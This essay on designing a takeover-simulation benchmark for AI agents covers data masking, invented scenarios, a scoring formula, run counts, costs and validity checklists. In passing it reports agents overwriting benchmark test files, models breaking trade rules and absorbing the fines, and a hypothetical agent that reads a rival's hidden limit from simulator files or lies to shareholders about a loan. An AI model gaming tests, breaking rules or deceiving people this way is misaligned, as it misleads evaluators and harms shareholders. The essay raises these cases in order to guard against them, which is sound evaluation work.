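In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same industry. Commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how often each company was in the news. A detail such as a drug approval or a number of stores can identify a company almost as well as its name.

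Masking works much better on plain numbers. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave trading agents only share prices and figures calculated from them, with the companies and dates disguised. When ten models tried to identify the shares, none was right on its first guess more than 3% of the time. The disguise also changed how agents behaved. One model recommended a share as a "defensive blue-chip" when given the ticker symbol, but declined to trade in all 25 trials when given the same numbers without it. A takeover replay would be harder to disguise because takeovers consist largely of text.

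A model can recognize a company without remembering what happened to it. Dehkordi and colleagues found no sign that recognition improved the forecasts, and giving one of the best models the real names didn't help it. But to benefit from memory, their models would have had to remember thousands of daily price movements, while a model in a replayed takeover would need to remember only one price.

Heavier masking can also remove useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) warns that a company's identity can be useful context. For example, the same announcement may be worse news from a struggling retailer, and a reader who doesn't know which company made it may miss that.

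Invented deals are therefore the better basis for the test. Allen and McDonald recommend generating scenarios with random but balanced settings, refreshing them periodically, and letting agents reach them only through an interface, so that the full scenarios don't end up in training data. Evaluators could base the premiums, fees and delays on those typical of real deals. They could also run Dehkordi and colleagues' recognition test by asking models which of four real takeovers an invented one resembles. If the models consistently pick the same one, the scenario is probably too close to that deal.

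Even invented scenarios can give misleading scores if developers keep adjusting a harness until it does well on them. Dehkordi and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their analysis in advance and looking at the final test data only once. Their own model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's price movements in the last practice period, but 0.020 in the final test. A takeover test should have practice scenarios for developers and hidden ones for the published score.

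### Why winning the company is a poor score

A bidder can always win by offering too much. A better score starts with *G*, the value the bidder gained after all its costs. The simulator can calculate this exactly because it knows what Tarn is worth to Alder. The evaluator then runs a simple reference policy in the agent's place, as CEO Arena did in its matched replacements, and calls its gain *R*. *M* is the most that a bidder who knew the whole state could have gained, and *P* is a penalty for unlawful conduct. The score is

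score = (*G* − *R*)/*M* − *P*.

Suppose the reference policy opens at $36 and adds $3 whenever Birch outbids it. Birch stops at $41, so the policy wins at $42. It gains $3 on each of 100 million shares and spends $100 million on bankers, lawyers and loans, so *R* is $200 million. A bidder who knew Birch's limit could have won at just over $41, so *M* is about $300 million.

In the first of two invented runs, the agent relies on its early estimate of $50 and raises its bid straight to $48 to end the contest. In the second, it signs an agreement at $40, declines to match Birch's $41 and collects a termination fee of $120 million.

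| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Wins Tarn | yes | no |
| Gain or loss before costs | −$300 million | $120 million |
| Costs | $100 million | $50 million |
| *G* | −$400 million | $70 million |
| Score, with no penalty | −2.00 | −0.43 |

A test that counted victories would rank the first run above the second, although the first cost Alder's shareholders $400 million. The second run scores higher than doing nothing, which scores −0.67, but its score is still negative because Alder could have matched $41 for a company worth $45. The formula therefore lowers the score for excessive caution as well as for overpaying.

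The penalty should be separate from the money. In *Business Arena*, a simulation by Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, an agent runs an import-export shop and pays fines if it trades without the required permits. The fine for the *k*th illegal sale is

max($500, 15% of the order) × min(*k*, 5),

so ten small violations cost $20,000, a quarter of the shop's starting money. These fines ruined some of the weaker models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro finished first despite average fines of about $2,900, while Claude Fable 5, in third place, had none. If the only punishment is a fine, an agent may treat it as a business expense.

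In the Tarn design, *P* could be 0.25 for a late filing and 1 for a deliberate lie to shareholders. As long as the reference policy doesn't lose money, a penalty of 1 prevents any agent that tells such a lie from getting a positive score. For example, an agent that won at $41.50 by inventing a loan would gain $250 million, which would score 0.17 before the penalty and −0.83 after it.

### Realism against ease of scoring

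According to Pan and colleagues, the more realistic any business simulation is, the harder it is to score. Real markets have hidden information, changing conditions and no single correct course of action. Simplified markets are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult. Pan and colleagues built a complicated market with data from the trading site Alibaba.com and scored only the shop's final value. To interpret that number, they compared the agents' results with those of strategies written by experts.

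Fifteen models each ran the shop ten times for 30 simulated days, starting with $80,000. Average final values ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51% of the runs lost money. The strongest expert strategy reached $436,195 using only information available to the agents. Several quite different expert strategies beat most of the models, which suggests that success in the simulator doesn't depend on one narrow trick. A takeover test could likewise use several reference policies, such as a patient bidder, one that opens high to scare off rivals, and one that negotiates only in private.

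Pan and colleagues also checked whether each part of the simulation rewards the skill it is supposed to test. A program that chose products from evidence about demand finished with $144,069, compared with $80,433 for one that bought only the cheapest products and $65,816 for one that bought in bulk indiscriminately. But the simulation gave little reason to cultivate good suppliers. A program that built up relationships with preferred suppliers finished with $104,904, slightly less than the $105,382 of one that had no preferred suppliers.

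The Tarn design needs the same checks. An evaluator could write one bidder that ignores the regulator, one that never reads Tarn's documents and one that offers its highest price on the first day. If the bidder that ignores the regulator scores as well as one that plans for it, the test does not measure planning for the regulator.

Business Arena can also save a run at any point and continue it with a different decision. In a takeover test, this would let an evaluator change one offer without replaying everything before it.

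### How many runs, and what they would cost

One run says little about an agent, because small differences early in a contest can decide it. Suppose one agent beats the reference policy in 60% of its runs and another does so in 50%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

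A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so an evaluator should plan for roughly 390 runs per agent.

Each of the 390 runs should use a different scenario. If 78 scenarios were played five times each, the results within a scenario would resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the 390 runs would carry only as much information as about 177 independent ones.

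Using the full score instead of counting successes would reduce the number of runs needed. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two agents would take about 141 runs each. If both agents played the same scenarios and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 71 runs each would be enough.

Business Arena's results show how easily evaluators can overestimate the precision of their results. Pan and colleagues calculate a reliability of 0.63 for a single run, 0.89 for an average of five and 0.94 for an average of ten, where 1 would mean that chance played no part. These figures are high partly because the models differ so much. But the top two were only about $20,000 apart, and their results varied so widely between runs that confirming the gap would take about 136 runs of each model. All the runs also used the same simulated market, so the ranking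 might change in another.

The cost of a run depends mainly on who plays the other parties. On DeepFinance, GPT-6 Astra cost $6.73 for a task that takes a professional about 27 hours. If a takeover involves 20 tasks of that size, the agent's work would cost about $135. If language models play Tarn's board and Birch, and each uses as much as the agent, a run would cost about $405. Using five human experts instead, each working two eight-hour days at $200 an hour, would add $16,000 to the agent's $135.

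| Other players | One run | 390 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $135 | $53,000 |
| Language models | $405 | $158,000 |
| Human experts | $16,135 | $6.3 million |

These are rough guesses, and they leave out the cost of building the simulator and having lawyers and bankers check it. Time is less of a problem. In the stock-trading test by Zhu and colleagues, running a model three times through more than two years of simulated trading took 6 to 12 hours, and an evaluator can run many takeover contests at once.

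### Checking the test itself

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for verifying that an agent can succeed at a test only if it has the skill in question, that the grader recognizes success correctly, and that the published results include an explanation of the test's weaknesses. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with the tasks, seven with the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Several of the mistakes they found could easily happen in a takeover test.

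| Mistake in an existing benchmark | The same mistake in a takeover test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks | An agent that never bids does well whenever Tarn is a bad purchase | Publish the score for doing nothing |
| Agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's test files | An agent finds Birch's limit in the simulator's files | Run the simulator on a separate machine |
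| Website changes broke 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld | A real web page or legal rule changes after release | Freeze all documents and rules |
| WebArena's AI judge accepted empty answers | An AI judge accepts a promise of money without proof | Compare the judge's decisions with lawyers' |

The checklist also recommends writing a program that can solve the tasks, to prove that they are possible. In the Tarn design, a bidder that can see the whole state would serve as this program, and the evaluator already needs such a bidder to calculate *M*.

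*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied the checklist to its own benchmark and found that the main gap was the lack of human researchers for comparison. A takeover test would probably have a similar gap, since few evaluators could pay experienced bankers to play hundreds of contests. Business students, who already play exercises like Bruner and colleagues' in their courses, could provide a cheaper comparison, though few will have worked on a real takeover.
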